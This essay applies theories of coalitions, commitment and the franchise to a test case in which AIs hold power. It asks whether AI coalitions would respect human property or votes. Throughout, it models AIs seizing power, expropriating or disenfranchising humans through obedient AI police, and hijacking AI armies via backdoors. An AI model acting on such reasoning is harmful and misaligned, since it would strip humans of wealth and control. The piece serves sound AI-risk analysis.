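Members of a coalition need protection from their own leader too. A leader fighting for power promises his supporters rewards, but after he wins he is tempted to withhold them. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, calls this a central problem of politics. If supporters expect a leader to cheat them, they won't fight for him.

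Suppose the throne is worth 2,000 to a new king, who has given each of his ten captains an estate worth 100. If he took back one estate, losing that captain's support would raise his chance of being overthrown by three percentage points, an expected loss of 60, so he would gain 40 by cheating. Every captain can work this out in advance. Now suppose the captains meet regularly and would all desert a king who cheated any of them. He would then lose the throne if he took even one estate, so he doesn't take any.

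In Myerson's model, an absolute leader can credibly recruit only limited support, and he does better if he organises his supporters into a court that could bring him down. A leader who expects to fight for his throne therefore has his own reason to want constitutional limits, contrary to the usual view that subjects force them on a reluctant ruler.

But the court protects its own members. The captains would desert if the ruler seized a captain's estate, because each could be next, but they might not care if he seized a farmer's field. In a later article, Myerson considers a wider kind of protection. Where people can speak and organise freely, robbing an investor could cause a scandal that forces the leader out of office. A ruler with tight control of his country faces little risk of this, so people may be afraid to invest there.

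Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions restrain a dictator only when they give other powerful people access to the state, which makes those people potential challengers and leaves him less discretion over power and resources. A minister has some hold over the dictator if he controls a budget and can give orders to officials, but not if he only attends council meetings.

### Weaknesses of the theory

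North and colleagues describe the history in their book as "examples and illumination rather than conclusive tests of our ideas". Their theory would also be hard to test, because a rent depends on what someone would have earned otherwise, which nobody observes. One can therefore always explain peace by saying that elites' rents were large enough, and war by saying that they were too small.

The political scientist Robert Bates, who reviewed *Violence and Social Orders* in the *Journal of Economic Literature* (2010), had proposed a theory closer to Olson's, in which an armed man protects his clients as long as he gets more from defending them than from robbing them. North and colleagues object that this assumes armed people and rich people are separate groups, which in most societies they are not. They think a ruler will keep leaving productive property alone only if its owner is strong and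 well organised. If they are right, even a productive peasant is less safe than Olson's theory implies.

*Access Orders and the 'New' New Institutional Economics of Development* (2016) criticises the other half of the theory, the open-access order, for keeping key features of neoclassical economics, the mainstream approach that explains much through market competition. Rich democracies also have lobbies and protected industries, so the contrast between the two orders may be too sharp. North and colleagues accept that every government creates rents, but they think competition erodes them much faster in an open-access order.

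Large rents discourage war only if war would destroy them. Sánchez de la Sierra found that attacks in Congo became much more common when a rise in the price of coltan increased the rents from the mines. In the example of the valley, the salt trade keeps the peace because war would ruin it. If all the captains' income came instead from a mine that fighting couldn't damage, each would get 50 in peace and the winner of a war would get 100, so a captain would attack if he thought his chance of winning was above 55 per cent. AIs that depended on chip factories and power grids, which are easy to wreck, would have more reason to keep the peace than AIs fighting over land.

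### Would humans be members of an AI coalition?

If a single AI holds all the power, this theory gives no reason to expect it to respect the property of the humans in the test case, because that AI has no coalition to keep together. If several AIs share power, the humans might be members of their coalition, clients of a member, or outsiders.

The surest way for humans to be members is to be dangerous, which doesn't require being able to win a war. In the valley, someone who couldn't beat either captain but could destroy salt works worth 8 a year might get up to 8 a year for leaving the works alone. Humans could pose this kind of threat if they held codes that the AIs needed to run their power stations. But the AIs would then have a strong reason to build power stations that didn't need the codes, and North and colleagues expect coalitions to expel members who have become weak. Humans would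 have to keep their threat working against opponents who controlled the engineers and the police.

Unarmed people can be members if they supply something the armed members need. In the earliest states, priests helped gather and distribute what farmers produced. The AIs in the test case can do this themselves. Humans own valuable assets, but those assets would keep producing income without the humans unless the AIs ran the assets worse than the humans did.

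Letting humans in would also leave the AIs with less. If the captains gave an unarmed third party 40 of their 100 a year, each would keep 30, which is no more than he expects from fighting. A small share would not endanger the peace, so humans who owned 1 per cent of the economy would be easier to admit than humans who owned half of it, but the AIs would still need a reason to admit them.

Humans might also have a claim as past supporters. If they had built an AI and helped it win power, it might have promised to respect their property in return. Myerson thinks leaders are tempted to deny such debts, and the temptation is stronger when the supporters have no more help to give. The promise would be credible if the AI's current supporters would desert it for cheating the humans. They would have reason to if they thought an AI that cheated its old allies would later cheat them.

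### Humans as clients

Humans who could not be members might still find patrons. Like the favoured owners in Mexico, they could share their income with someone able to make trouble for the ruler, in this case an AI. But if only one AI could protect an estate that yielded 50 a year, it could charge nearly 50 a year, leaving the owner little better off than if the AI had taken the estate. Several AIs competing for clients would charge less, unless they agreed not to compete.

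The patron might also rob its own client. Suppose an AI manages human investments that yield 50 a year and keeps 5 as a fee. If another AI seized the investments, the manager would lose its fee, so it has a reason to defend them. But it would gain 45 a year by taking them for itself. It would have less reason to do so if it also earned 200 a year managing investments for AIs who would leave if it stole from any client. Those AIs might not leave over a human client, though, just as the captains might not desert over a farmer's field.

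Humans who held shares in the same companies as AIs would have allies against anyone who attacked those companies, though not against the AI shareholders themselves.

Humans might also have seats in the AI government, but by Meng's reasoning these would matter only if they came with control of something. A human minister of justice whose department consisted entirely of AIs would have power only if those AIs obeyed the minister in a dispute with the ruler. GSDRC, a research service on governance and development, notes in its summary of the 2007 paper that limited-access orders can adopt the institutions that foreign donors recommend without changing how they really work. An AI coalition could likewise keep human elections and land registries going while it made all the important decisions elsewhere.

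### Would AIs meet the doorstep conditions?

AIs might set up courts for themselves more easily than medieval barons did, because they could keep exact records and check one another's accounts. But before they could have the same rights, their law would have to decide what counts as a person. If an AI that owes money makes a thousand copies of itself, a court needs to know which of them owes the debt, and whether one that has since been retrained still does.

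An AI would not meet the condition about organisations that outlive their members just by being long-lived. North and colleagues call an organisation "perpetual" if its identity doesn't depend on who belongs to it, and they stress that this is different from being immortal. An AI that ruled for a thousand years and could dissolve any company at will would resemble a Roman emperor who never died. Its subjects would avoid a succession struggle, but their charters would still depend on one ruler's will. To meet the condition, the AIs would need offices and companies whose obligations still held after an AI had left or been replaced by a new model.

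Consolidating the military might be easy for AIs, since one system could control every drone and police robot. Disciplining that system afterwards would be difficult. The AIs that made its chips and generated its electricity could threaten to stop, so they would have a better chance of restraining it than English merchants would have had against a king with a loyal army. They would lose this advantage if the military system could seize the factories and run them itself.

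All three conditions take time to develop, and AIs may not have enough of it. If each new generation of models is much stronger than the last, the coalition will have to divide its privileges again every few years. It would then stay fragile, and human property, like the widow's farm, would be a convenient way to compensate its members.

If the AIs did establish impersonal rights, whether humans were protected would depend largely on how the AIs defined who held them. A rule that protected every registered shareholder would automatically cover human shareholders, and somebody would have to propose an exception to exclude them. But humans would be left out from the start if the rule protected only registered AIs.

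The elites who opened up access in the nineteenth century could expect to gain from the work, trade and ideas of the people they admitted. The humans in the test case could offer AIs their capital, but AIs strong enough to take it would gain little from admitting its owners on equal terms. Humans might therefore remain like the copyholders, who had some customary rights but not the standing of full owners. England's copyholders did become full owners when Parliament abolished copyhold in the 1920s, but by then they could vote, and more than 260 years had passed since the act of 1660.

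## Acemoglu and Robinson on inclusive institutions

In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson argue that most people's property is seldom secure for long unless most people share political power. England's copyholders could vote by the time Parliament made them full owners, and Acemoglu and Robinson would expect the vote to come first. Dizikes (2026) reports in *Retooling to help democracy revive* that they shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with Simon Johnson for studies linking growth to stable democratic institutions, including property rights.

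Acemoglu and Robinson call economic institutions inclusive if they give most people secure property, impartial courts and the freedom to choose an occupation or start a business. Extractive economic institutions let a small group take income from everyone else. Political institutions are inclusive if they spread power widely and the state is strong enough to enforce its laws. They are extractive if a few people hold all the power, or if the state is too weak to keep order.

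Some owners can be secure under extractive institutions, as in Díaz's Mexico. The sugar planters of colonial Barbados had firm title to their land, but most people on the island were slaves, whom the law treated as the planters' property.

De jure and de facto power together determine a society's economic rules and who will have de jure power in the future. A crowd that can storm the palace has de facto power, but it loses that power when people go home. A group that is briefly strong therefore has good reason to demand a change in the law that will still help it when it is weak again.

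### Why rulers don't sell good policy

Suppose a king's salt monopoly earns him 10 a year and costs his merchants 30. They could pay him 20 a year to abolish it, and each side would be 10 better off. The economist Ronald Coase argued that people who can bargain freely and enforce their contracts will reach deals like this, whoever starts out with the rights. If the same were true of politics, even a greedy ruler would choose the policies that produced the most wealth and take his share in cash.

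Acemoglu (2002) explains in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* why such deals fail. If the king keeps his power, he can take the 20 and bring back the monopoly next year. If he gives up his power, the merchants can stop paying him, and he can't force them to continue. They could pay him a large sum in advance, but they would then control the courts and could take it back.

The humans in the test case resemble a king who has abdicated in return for a pension. If they handed power to AIs because the AIs promised to respect human property, they would also give up the means of enforcing that promise.

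Rulers may also choose bad policies because they are mistaken, as Olson could have said of Mao. Acemoglu accepts that beliefs differ, but he thinks rulers choose bad policies mainly because those policies benefit them. Mistaken beliefs might explain why North Korea chose central planning in the 1940s, but they don't easily explain why its leaders kept it for decades after South Korea had become much richer.

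A ruler who deals with the same people every year can make some promises credible through reputation. In Acemoglu's model, farmers under such a ruler can be safer with a more wasteful tax. Suppose keeping an agreement with his farmers is worth 100 to the ruler, so he will break it if a single harvest is worth more than that. If each farmer pays a fixed tax and keeps the rest, each has good reason to plant more, and none considers that a bigger total harvest will tempt the ruler. The harvest could reach 120, and he would seize it. A tax on every extra bushel would discourage planting and could keep the harvest below 100, in which case he would keep the agreement.

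Human wealth in the test case could become the same kind of temptation, because an AI boom might multiply the value of human land while a ruler's benefit from not seizing it stayed the same.

*The Political Coase Theorem*, a laboratory study, supports the general argument about commitment. Players reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even when this required redistributing political power.

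### When growth threatens the ruler

A ruler may turn down a profitable change because it would strengthen his opponents. Suppose a king collects 100 a year and has a 2 per cent chance each year of losing his throne. A railway would raise his revenue to 120, but it would also help rebels to organise and raise that chance to 5 per cent. If he values a guaranteed 100 next year as much as 95 today, the throne is worth about 1,450 to him without the railway and 1,230 with it. He therefore blocks the railway, even though it would make him and his subjects richer while he remained in power.

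Acemoglu and Robinson give a similar example in Francis I of Austria, who opposed a railway because he feared it would bring revolution. In an earlier paper, *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), they argue that rulers are most likely to block new technology when they are neither very secure nor facing strong competition. A secure king has little to fear from a railway, and one with strong rivals risks losing power if he blocks it.

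An AI ruler might have similar reasons to hold back newer AIs. It would have less reason to fear rich humans, as long as they couldn't use their money to buy chips or hire AI soldiers. If they could, the ruler would have reason to take their wealth for its own safety as well as for gain.

### Why the rich gave away votes

Nineteenth-century elites gave votes to people who were likely to tax them. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that the elites did this to prevent revolution. The threat of revolution explains why they conceded something, but not why they conceded votes instead of handing out money and keeping their power.

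In a hypothetical country of 100 people, 20 owners hold all the political power and earn 85 a year each, while 80 workers earn 10 each. Taxes can't go above 40 per cent, because people would then move all their work off the books. If the government collected 40 per cent from everyone and shared it equally, each person would receive 10, leaving a worker with 16 and an owner with 61.

In most years a revolt would fail. But in an occasional year, perhaps after a lost war, the workers could overthrow the owners and take everything. The fighting would destroy more than half the economy and leave each worker with 14 a year from then on. The owners would get nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, each possible future has the following value to a worker in a year when revolt is possible:

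| What the worker expects | Value today |
|---|---|
| No transfers, ever | 100 |
| Full transfers only when revolt is possible, one year in ten | 111 |
| Revolution | 140 |
| Full transfers only when revolt is possible, eight years in ten | 149 |
| Full transfers every year | 160 |

In a quiet year, the owners pay nothing. In a dangerous year, they would like to buy off the workers with the highest possible transfers and stop paying once the danger has passed. The workers can foresee this. If dangerous years come only once in ten, temporary transfers are worth 111 to the workers and revolution is worth 140, so they would revolt. The owners could promise to keep paying in quiet years, but the workers would not believe them.

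The owners therefore give the workers the vote. Workers are the majority, so they will set the tax at 40 per cent every year, which is worth 160 to each of them. The workers accept, and each owner keeps 61 a year instead of losing everything.

A more frequent threat of revolt can produce less democracy. If the workers could revolt in eight years out of ten, they would expect the transfers to continue most of the time. The owners could then prevent a revolt with a tax of about 33 per cent in those years and keep their power.

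Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) posted a correction to the paper, so the example needs a stricter test than the one in the original proof. Workers might accept temporary transfers now if they expected to get the vote in the next dangerous year. When danger comes once in ten years, waiting is worth about 134 to them, so they would still revolt. When it comes once in five years, waiting is worth about 145, and the owners can put off giving them the vote. In this example, the model makes a clear prediction only when threats are quite rare or very frequent.

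The workers must also be able to win, since the owners concede nothing in a year when a revolt would fail. Democracy must offer the workers more than revolution does. The workers must be able to act together, and Acemoglu and Robinson justify this condition by assuming that anyone who doesn't join the revolt can be denied a share of the spoils. Finally, once the workers have the vote, it must be impossible to take away. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that coups happen, but assume that excluding people becomes difficult once they have votes and parties.

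### Britain, France and Germany

Britain's prime minister, Earl Grey, said in 1831 that the principle of his electoral reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution." Riots had spread through the countryside the year before. Parliament extended the vote again in 1867, a year after riots in Hyde Park. This raised the number of voters by about 80 per cent, to 2.52 million, and workers now outnumbered all other voters in every urban constituency. Taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 per cent in 1927.

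The reform of 1832 fits the model less well. It raised the electorate to only 813,000 and left some 23 million people without a vote. In the model, giving votes to some of the poor doesn't make a promise credible unless the poor become the majority of voters. Acemoglu and Robinson say they could add a middle class to the model to allow for gradual reforms.

Better evidence that fear mattered in 1832 comes from Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck's *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), which maps the rural riots between the elections of 1830 and 1831. Constituencies with more riots within ten kilometres then elected more supporters of reform. This doesn't rule out other motives, such as the hope of winning new voters for one's party.

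Germany had the largest left-wing party in Europe, yet its rulers built a welfare state without giving up power. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that German workers were so well organised that they could expect the benefits to last. Full democracy came only in 1919, after military defeat greatly increased the threat of revolution. But nobody measured how often German or British workers could have won a revolt, so it is easy to pick a frequency that fits the outcome.

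France shows that voting rights can be taken away. It introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850, and had a coup in 1851.

### Are owners safer in a democracy?

Democracy protects ordinary people from a ruling elite, but it also gives them the power to tax owners. In the example, the owners' only protection against a tax above 40 per cent is that people can move their work off the books. If nobody could hide anything, and everyone went on producing as before, the majority would set the tax at 100 per cent, and each owner's income would fall from 85 to 25.

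Real majorities have been less greedy. *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, by Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, finds that inequality does not consistently fall after countries become democratic, and reports some evidence that it tends to rise where landholding was very unequal to begin with. One possible reason is that rich people who lose their formal privileges buy influence in other ways.

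A lack of democracy doesn't guarantee that owners are safe either. South Korea redistributed half its agricultural land in the 1949 reform, and Taiwan redistributed about a quarter between 1949 and 1953. Both democratised only decades later. Acemoglu and Robinson think both governments redistributed land because they feared communist revolution. The governments used the landlords' property to help secure peace, much as the two captains could use the widow's farm.

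Acemoglu told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, that he wasn't opposed to a wealth tax, but he thought it would work less efficiently in one city than nationally because places compete for wealthy residents. As in Thompson's case of rival AIs, this competition protects only people who can move their property elsewhere.

### What deaths in the colonies can tell us

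Countries with secure property rights are richer, but this may be partly because rich countries can afford better courts. To measure how institutions affect income in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2001) looked for something that had shaped institutions long ago but would not affect incomes today in any other way. They chose the death rates of Europeans, mostly soldiers, in the colonies.

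Europeans settled in large numbers where they could survive, and set up institutions that protected their own property. Where disease killed them, they more often sent a few officials to extract wealth. These institutions tended to survive independence. The recorded death rate was below 9 per thousand a year in New Zealand and about 2,000 per thousand in Nigeria. (A rate can exceed 1,000 when the replacements die too.)

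For 64 former colonies, the study compares these death rates with income per head in 1995 and with a ten-point rating of safety from expropriation between 1985 and 1995. It estimates that one extra point on this rating makes a country about two and a half times as rich. Chile scored about 2.2 points higher than Nigeria, so by this estimate it should have been about eight times as rich, and it was in fact about eleven times as rich.

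Edward Glaeser and three co-authors (2004) disputed this in *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* Settlers brought education and skills as well as laws, so low death rates might have made countries richer through schooling. Glaeser and his co-authors also objected to the rating, because a dictator who chooses to respect property can score as well as a government that has no choice. They argued that poor countries often escape poverty under dictators with good policies and improve their political institutions later.

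David Albouy (2012) found that Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson had assigned 36 of their 64 countries death rates from other countries, and that some rates came from soldiers on campaign, who die faster than soldiers in barracks. After he allowed for these problems, death rates no longer reliably predicted institutions. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson replied that he had dropped almost 60 per cent of their sample, including all of Latin America, and had classified the campaigns inconsistently. They found that once they limited the influence of the most extreme death rates, their results held up even under strong versions of his criticisms.

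The reply makes it harder to attribute the pattern to a few bad numbers, but it can't separate the effect of the settlers' laws from that of their skills. The precise estimate therefore deserves much less confidence than the general idea that secure property helps growth.

The colonial evidence is also discouraging for anyone outside the ruling group. Institutions in these colonies were inclusive for the settlers, whose secure farms were often on land that had belonged to other people. The settlers' success gave them no reason to return it.

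### Does democracy pay?

If democracy makes a country richer, a ruler with an encompassing interest might accept it for the extra revenue. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu, Restrepo and Robinson, 2019) estimates that becoming a democracy raises income per head by about 20 per cent in the long run. A simple comparison would be misleading, because countries often become democracies during a recession and would have recovered anyway. One way the economists addressed this, according to an earlier version of the study quoted in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read*, was to use four years of past income to predict how likely each country was to democratise, then compare countries that did with countries that almost did. Over three decades the gain was again about 20 per cent, or roughly 0.6 per cent a year.

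This is the best evidence that inclusive political institutions bring economic gains that outweigh their costs, but only weak evidence that an AI ruler would want them. The published study attributes the gain mainly to more investment in capital, schooling and health. Schooling and health raise output because people do the work, so they would raise it less if AIs did the work instead. An AI ruler might get similar gains by giving votes to AIs.

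### What would human votes rest on?

Workers could frighten nineteenth-century governments because those governments relied on them. They could strike, refuse to pay taxes, desert from the army, or riot and hope that the soldiers wouldn't shoot. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could remove this influence step by step without any AI seizing power. As AIs replaced people in the economy, culture and government, institutions would have less reason to serve people.

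If humans did 2 per cent of the work in the test case, a strike could stop at most that 2 per cent, and AIs could soon replace the strikers. A tax strike would fail if AIs could deduct the tax from human accounts. Humans could refuse to serve in the army, but the army wouldn't need them.

Revolt would be no easier. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a dictator would no longer need people to run the state if obedient AIs could do it. It also warns that someone could take control of an AI army through a cyber-attack or a hidden backdoor. This would give de facto power only to whoever controlled the army, and most human owners would have to trust that person not to rob them.

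If a revolt can never succeed, the franchise model predicts that rulers will grant neither transfers nor votes. The humans in the test case might already have votes, though, from a time when they were stronger. In the model, those votes would protect them, but only because it assumes that nobody can take votes away.

Suppose the owners in the example could cancel the vote. Each would save 24 a year, so the twenty of them would gain 480 a year, worth 4,800 today, or nearly two years of the country's output. They would hold back only if cancelling the vote cost them at least that much. Risking a civil war might easily do so, but giving an order to AI police that always obey might cost almost nothing.

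Voters who can't defend their rights have lost them before. Black men in the American South gained the vote after the Civil War, under the protection of the federal army. After the army withdrew, white governments gradually took the vote away through violence, poll taxes and literacy tests. According to the historian C. Vann Woodward, Louisiana had 130,334 registered black voters in 1896 and 1,342 in 1904. The constitutional amendment that guaranteed their vote was in force the whole time, and the state's economy still depended on their work.

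In some ways humans would be in a weaker position than these voters, because AIs wouldn't need their work. But humans might have less to fear, since a group that votes only to keep what it has costs its rulers less than a group that votes for higher taxes. If humans owned 1 per cent of the economy, AIs might not bother to disenfranchise them until they got in the way.

Acemoglu and Robinson are less optimistic about permanent concessions in their later work than in their franchise model. Dizikes describes their book *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) as arguing that democratic government protects people both from the state and from one another, and notes that Acemoglu stresses the continuous effort self-government takes. They argue in the book that liberty survives only where society stays strong enough to keep an equally strong state in check. AI police would strengthen the state while the loss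 of work weakened human society.

Acemoglu's comments on AI concern a less extreme future than the test case, but they support the same conclusion. He told Lichtenberg that he doesn't think liberal democracy can survive if 50 to 70 per cent of people are jobless and feel dispensable. But he doesn't treat that future as inevitable. In *Harms of AI* (2021), he argues that the dangers come from using AI to strengthen companies and governments against workers and citizens, and that regulation could redirect research.

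### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues portray people as too passive. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, who attacked threshing machines from 1830. The workers threatened by AI include skilled professionals who may organise better than farm labourers did. Fear of losing power could cause a political upheaval before AI was capable of taking over. He also expects countries to take different paths, since the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and China's government controls its companies more tightly.

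These are good reasons to doubt that the test case will come about smoothly, or everywhere, but they don't help people who are already in it. Jedlička describes Kulveit and colleagues as assuming that AI-enhanced security forces would prevent a revolution, and in the test case that assumption is true. By contrast, the Swing rioters failed to stop the machines for good, but according to Aidt and Franck's evidence they helped to win the reform of 1832. They could do that because voters still had reason to fear them.

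People might therefore do best to demand lasting protection while they can still strike and revolt. *Position* (2026) similarly argues that governments should pass a tax on AI output before they come to depend on revenue from AI and lose their incentive to look after citizens. But a later government could repeal the tax, or keep collecting it and stop spending it on citizens. In the franchise model, the workers could be content with a vote because they would always be able to use it, whereas humans would need a concession that still worked after they could no longer strike or revolt.

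*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, another reply, puts such outcomes at about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also argues that handing decisions to AIs could be good for people if the AIs wanted what people wanted, and asks why people couldn't deal with problems as they emerged. The argument about shared goals doesn't apply to an AI that doesn't care about humans. Dealing with problems as they emerge could work early on, but each function people hand over makes it harder by taking away some of the power they would need to reverse course.

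### If AIs had the vote

Humans might also lose their property through a fair election. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) imagines unionised robots joining the workforce as legal persons in 2030. Humans become a minority of the electorate and have little political power even when they vote together.

The franchise model shows how such voters could tax human wealth. Suppose there are 100 voters, 95 AIs and 5 humans. Each human owns land that yields 10 a year, and each AI owns land that yields about 0.6. If a tax took all the income from land and the proceeds were shared equally, everyone would receive 1.1 a year. Each AI would gain about 0.5 and each human would lose 8.9, so the tax would pass 95 to 5. It would be expropriation by the definition used here, even though it applied to every landowner at the same rate.

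The AIs in this example own more land in total than the humans do, but this doesn't protect the humans from the tax. A voter gains from the tax if he owns less land than the average, and large human holdings raise the average. If AIs vote only for immediate gain, human land is safe from such a tax only when at least half of all voters own at least the average amount. Widespread landowning among AIs would therefore help only if most of them owned that much.

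The human share of the proceeds might also shrink. If the AIs copied themselves until there were 9,995 of them, each voter's payment would fall to about 0.01 a year. A rule of one vote per copy would reward any faction of AIs that made more copies, so the AIs might want to limit it. They could instead give owners votes in proportion to their wealth, as companies do with shareholders. Humans would then have influence while they stayed rich, but would still lose any vote in which the AIs acted together.

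A constitution could require compensation for any land taken, or an 80 per cent majority for new taxes. AIs with 95 per cent of the votes could pass those taxes without any human votes. Humans could instead have a veto over taxes on human property, which would protect them from being outvoted but not from AIs willing to ignore the veto.

AI voters might still reject the tax because of the precedent it would set. An AI that owned little land could own many shares, and it might not want a majority to be able to vote to take whatever a minority owns.

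## Would AI agents defend human owners to protect themselves?

If an AI voted against robbing humans because it feared the precedent, it would be defending their property to keep its own. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) uses game theory to explain when citizens protect one another from a ruler in this way. Officials respect rights only when it is in their interest, which depends on whether citizens can act together against an official who violates those rights. This is often hard, because a ruler who robs some citizens may leave the others alone.

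### Two groups and a ruler

Suppose two groups each earn 10 a year, and a ruler tries to take 4 from the first. Resisting costs a group 1. The groups can stop him if both resist, but if only one does, he still takes the 4.

| | Second group resists | Second group stays out |
|---|---|---|
| First group resists | First gets 9, second gets 9 | First gets 5, second gets 10 |
| First group gives in | First gets 6, second gets 9 | First gets 6, second gets 10 |

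If this could happen only once, the second group would stay out, because it gets 10 that way and 9 by resisting. The first group would foresee this and give in.

Now suppose the groups expect to face the same choice every year, and neither will ever help a group that has once stayed out. By staying out, the second group would save 1 now, but the ruler could then take 4 from it in every later year. It does better by helping if

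4d/(1 − d) ≥ 1,

which requires a discount factor of only 0.2. A ruler who expects both groups to resist takes from neither, so nobody has to fight.

But a different outcome is just as stable. The ruler takes 4 from the first group, gives 1 to the second and keeps 3. The second group gets 11, more than the 10 it would get under mutual defence. Neither group expects the other to resist, so neither resists. The ruler doesn't rob both, because they would each get 9 by resisting together and only 6 by giving in.

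In this example, the second group fights for the first because it may need the first group's help later. The humans in the test case cannot offer such help, so if AIs defended them, it would have to be because of what the AIs expected from one another.

### How merchants protected one another

Medieval merchants who traded abroad were also at the mercy of rulers they couldn't fight. In *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) argue that merchant guilds solved this problem, and that rulers gained too because the guilds made the rulers' promises of safety believable.

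Suppose a merchant brings goods worth 20 to a city each year and pays the ruler a toll of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the merchant's future tolls are worth 9 to the ruler, so the ruler gains by seizing the goods. But if 100 such merchants would all stay away after a single seizure, the ruler would lose tolls worth 900, so he doesn't seize any merchant's goods.

Boycotts are hard to sustain because they make goods scarce, so a merchant who sneaks in might pay a toll of 5 and still make an excellent profit. He can also trust the ruler not to rob him, because his future tolls are now worth 45 to the ruler. Avner Greif argues in *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* that guilds therefore needed a way to discipline their own members. Many guilds controlled trade in their home towns, so expulsion was expensive. Under Flemish rules of 1240, a merchant who defied the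 guild could no longer sell, lodge or eat with the others.

Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011) dispute this in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*. They argue that guilds had to be able to restrict their membership but didn't need to punish members who broke a boycott.

The history of Bruges shows how a ruler can learn whom he can safely mistreat. In 1280 German merchants in Bruges protested against their treatment by moving their trade to Aardenburg, and most of the other foreign traders moved too. They returned two years later under a new agreement. Bruges then respected the rights of the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but ignored its promises to the Germans. The German merchants' association included only those in Bruges at the time, so it couldn't stop other Germans from trading there during a boycott.

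The German towns gradually fixed this. When Bremen refused to join a boycott of Norway in 1284, the other towns shut Bremen's merchants out of all their trading posts abroad. From 1307 to 1309 the Germans boycotted Bruges without the other foreigners, and this time Bruges kept the agreement that followed. During another boycott in 1358, Bruges offered Cologne's merchants special privileges, but Cologne turned them down.

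Between these boycotts, the Italians kept trading in Bruges while the city cheated the Germans. Bruges was keeping its promises to the Italians, so they had no reason to see the cheating as a threat to themselves. The Germans eventually won because they could take their goods elsewhere, which human owners can't do with land or registered shares.

### Assadi's argument

Assadi thinks AIs would have reason to stand by human owners even if those owners had nothing to withhold. He argues that secure property is a focal point, an outcome people settle on because each expects the others to. The French drive on the right for this reason, not because the right is better. Assadi doesn't think people are born respecting property. Hunter-gatherers typically made a skilled hunter share his kill, and might ridicule, banish or murder one who refused.

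If AIs seized all human wealth, each AI would have reason to fear that its own wealth might be seized next. Even an AI that felt safe would find less to buy, because others would work and invest less. AIs that expected newer models to make them useless would have the most to fear. Assadi adds, more tentatively, that some AIs might want to retire and live on their savings.

This argument applies only if AIs own property, because an AI with no property can't lose it. Assadi therefore presents it as a reason to give AIs the right to earn wages and hold property. Human owners in the test case would be safer if AIs had spent years building up savings under the same law.

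The AIs must also stand to lose too much by switching to a different focal point. Assadi considers three alternatives, in which property rights belong only to a single superintelligent AI, only to AIs with superhuman powers of coordination, or to all AIs but no humans.

He also points to *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post by the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson thinks people should worry more about sharing a law with future AIs than about sharing values with them. But it matters whether AIs use this law among themselves, because if they have a separate law for humans, they can abolish it without disturbing their own.

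### Taking from everyone and taking from some

Assadi's historical evidence comes mostly from attempts to abolish property in general. Industrial output and harvests fell under War Communism, and he told AXRP that urban wages also fell by about two-thirds and the population of Moscow and what is now St Petersburg by almost 60 per cent.

But the Bolsheviks needed the work of the people they robbed, and AIs that robbed humans would not need theirs. Lenin's retreat within a few years is more relevant. He let peasants sell their grain again, and harvests recovered. He only had to reassure the people who were producing something, so he didn't have to give the landlords their estates back.

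Alaska is a better example of taking from one group, but another group could easily be targeted instead. If the other states could take everything from Alaska, they could do the same to Wyoming, which has even fewer people. Filan, who lives in one of the other states, observes that he is in much the same position as an Alaskan. An AI is in a different position from a human and would always know that it was an AI.

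People become afraid when they can't tell who will be targeted next, as foreigners did when the Inquisition was arresting Portuguese merchants. In Díaz's Mexico, by contrast, the favoured owners knew they were favoured and kept investing. AIs could easily tell whether a law against human ownership applied to them. It would be harder for them to know whether the law would stay limited to humans, and this part of Assadi's argument still holds.

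### What an AI would gain and risk

Suppose an AI owns 100 and would get another 5 as its share if it joined in seizing human wealth. If joining raises its chance of later losing everything from zero to p, it would end up with 105(1 − p) on average, compared with 100 if it refrained. It therefore refrains if p is greater than 5/105, or about 4.8%.

If AIs divided human wealth in proportion to what they already owned, this critical value of p would equal the human share of all wealth. One extra percentage point of risk would be enough to deter an AI if humans owned 1 per cent of the wealth, but it would take fifty points if they owned half. So humans would have more to fear from AIs early on, while humans still owned most of the wealth, than after AIs had become much richer.

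AIs could also take only part of human wealth. Taking a fifth would bring this AI only 1, but it would probably alarm other AIs much less than taking everything. Assadi himself expects some people to lose property in future wars and revolutions. AIs that repeated a modest levy every few years could end up with most human wealth without causing a panic.

The risk p includes only the danger that the seizure itself creates. If strong AIs would rob weak ones regardless of what had happened to humans, an AI would gain no safety by refraining. It would also gain none if the other AIs were going to seize human wealth without it, because the precedent would exist either way. In both cases, it would do better to take its 5. An AI has reason to defend humans only if it expects enough others to do the same, like the groups facing Weingast's ruler. If all the AIs expected to divide up human wealth, they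 would do so, even if each would have preferred that nobody did.

A single AI might also start the process. Filan imagines that each AI has a 0.5 per cent chance of attempting some expropriation. Once one tries, the others have less reason to hold back. With 100 AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one tried would be 39 per cent. Assadi finds this somewhat concerning, but suggests that AIs might police one another to protect the system.

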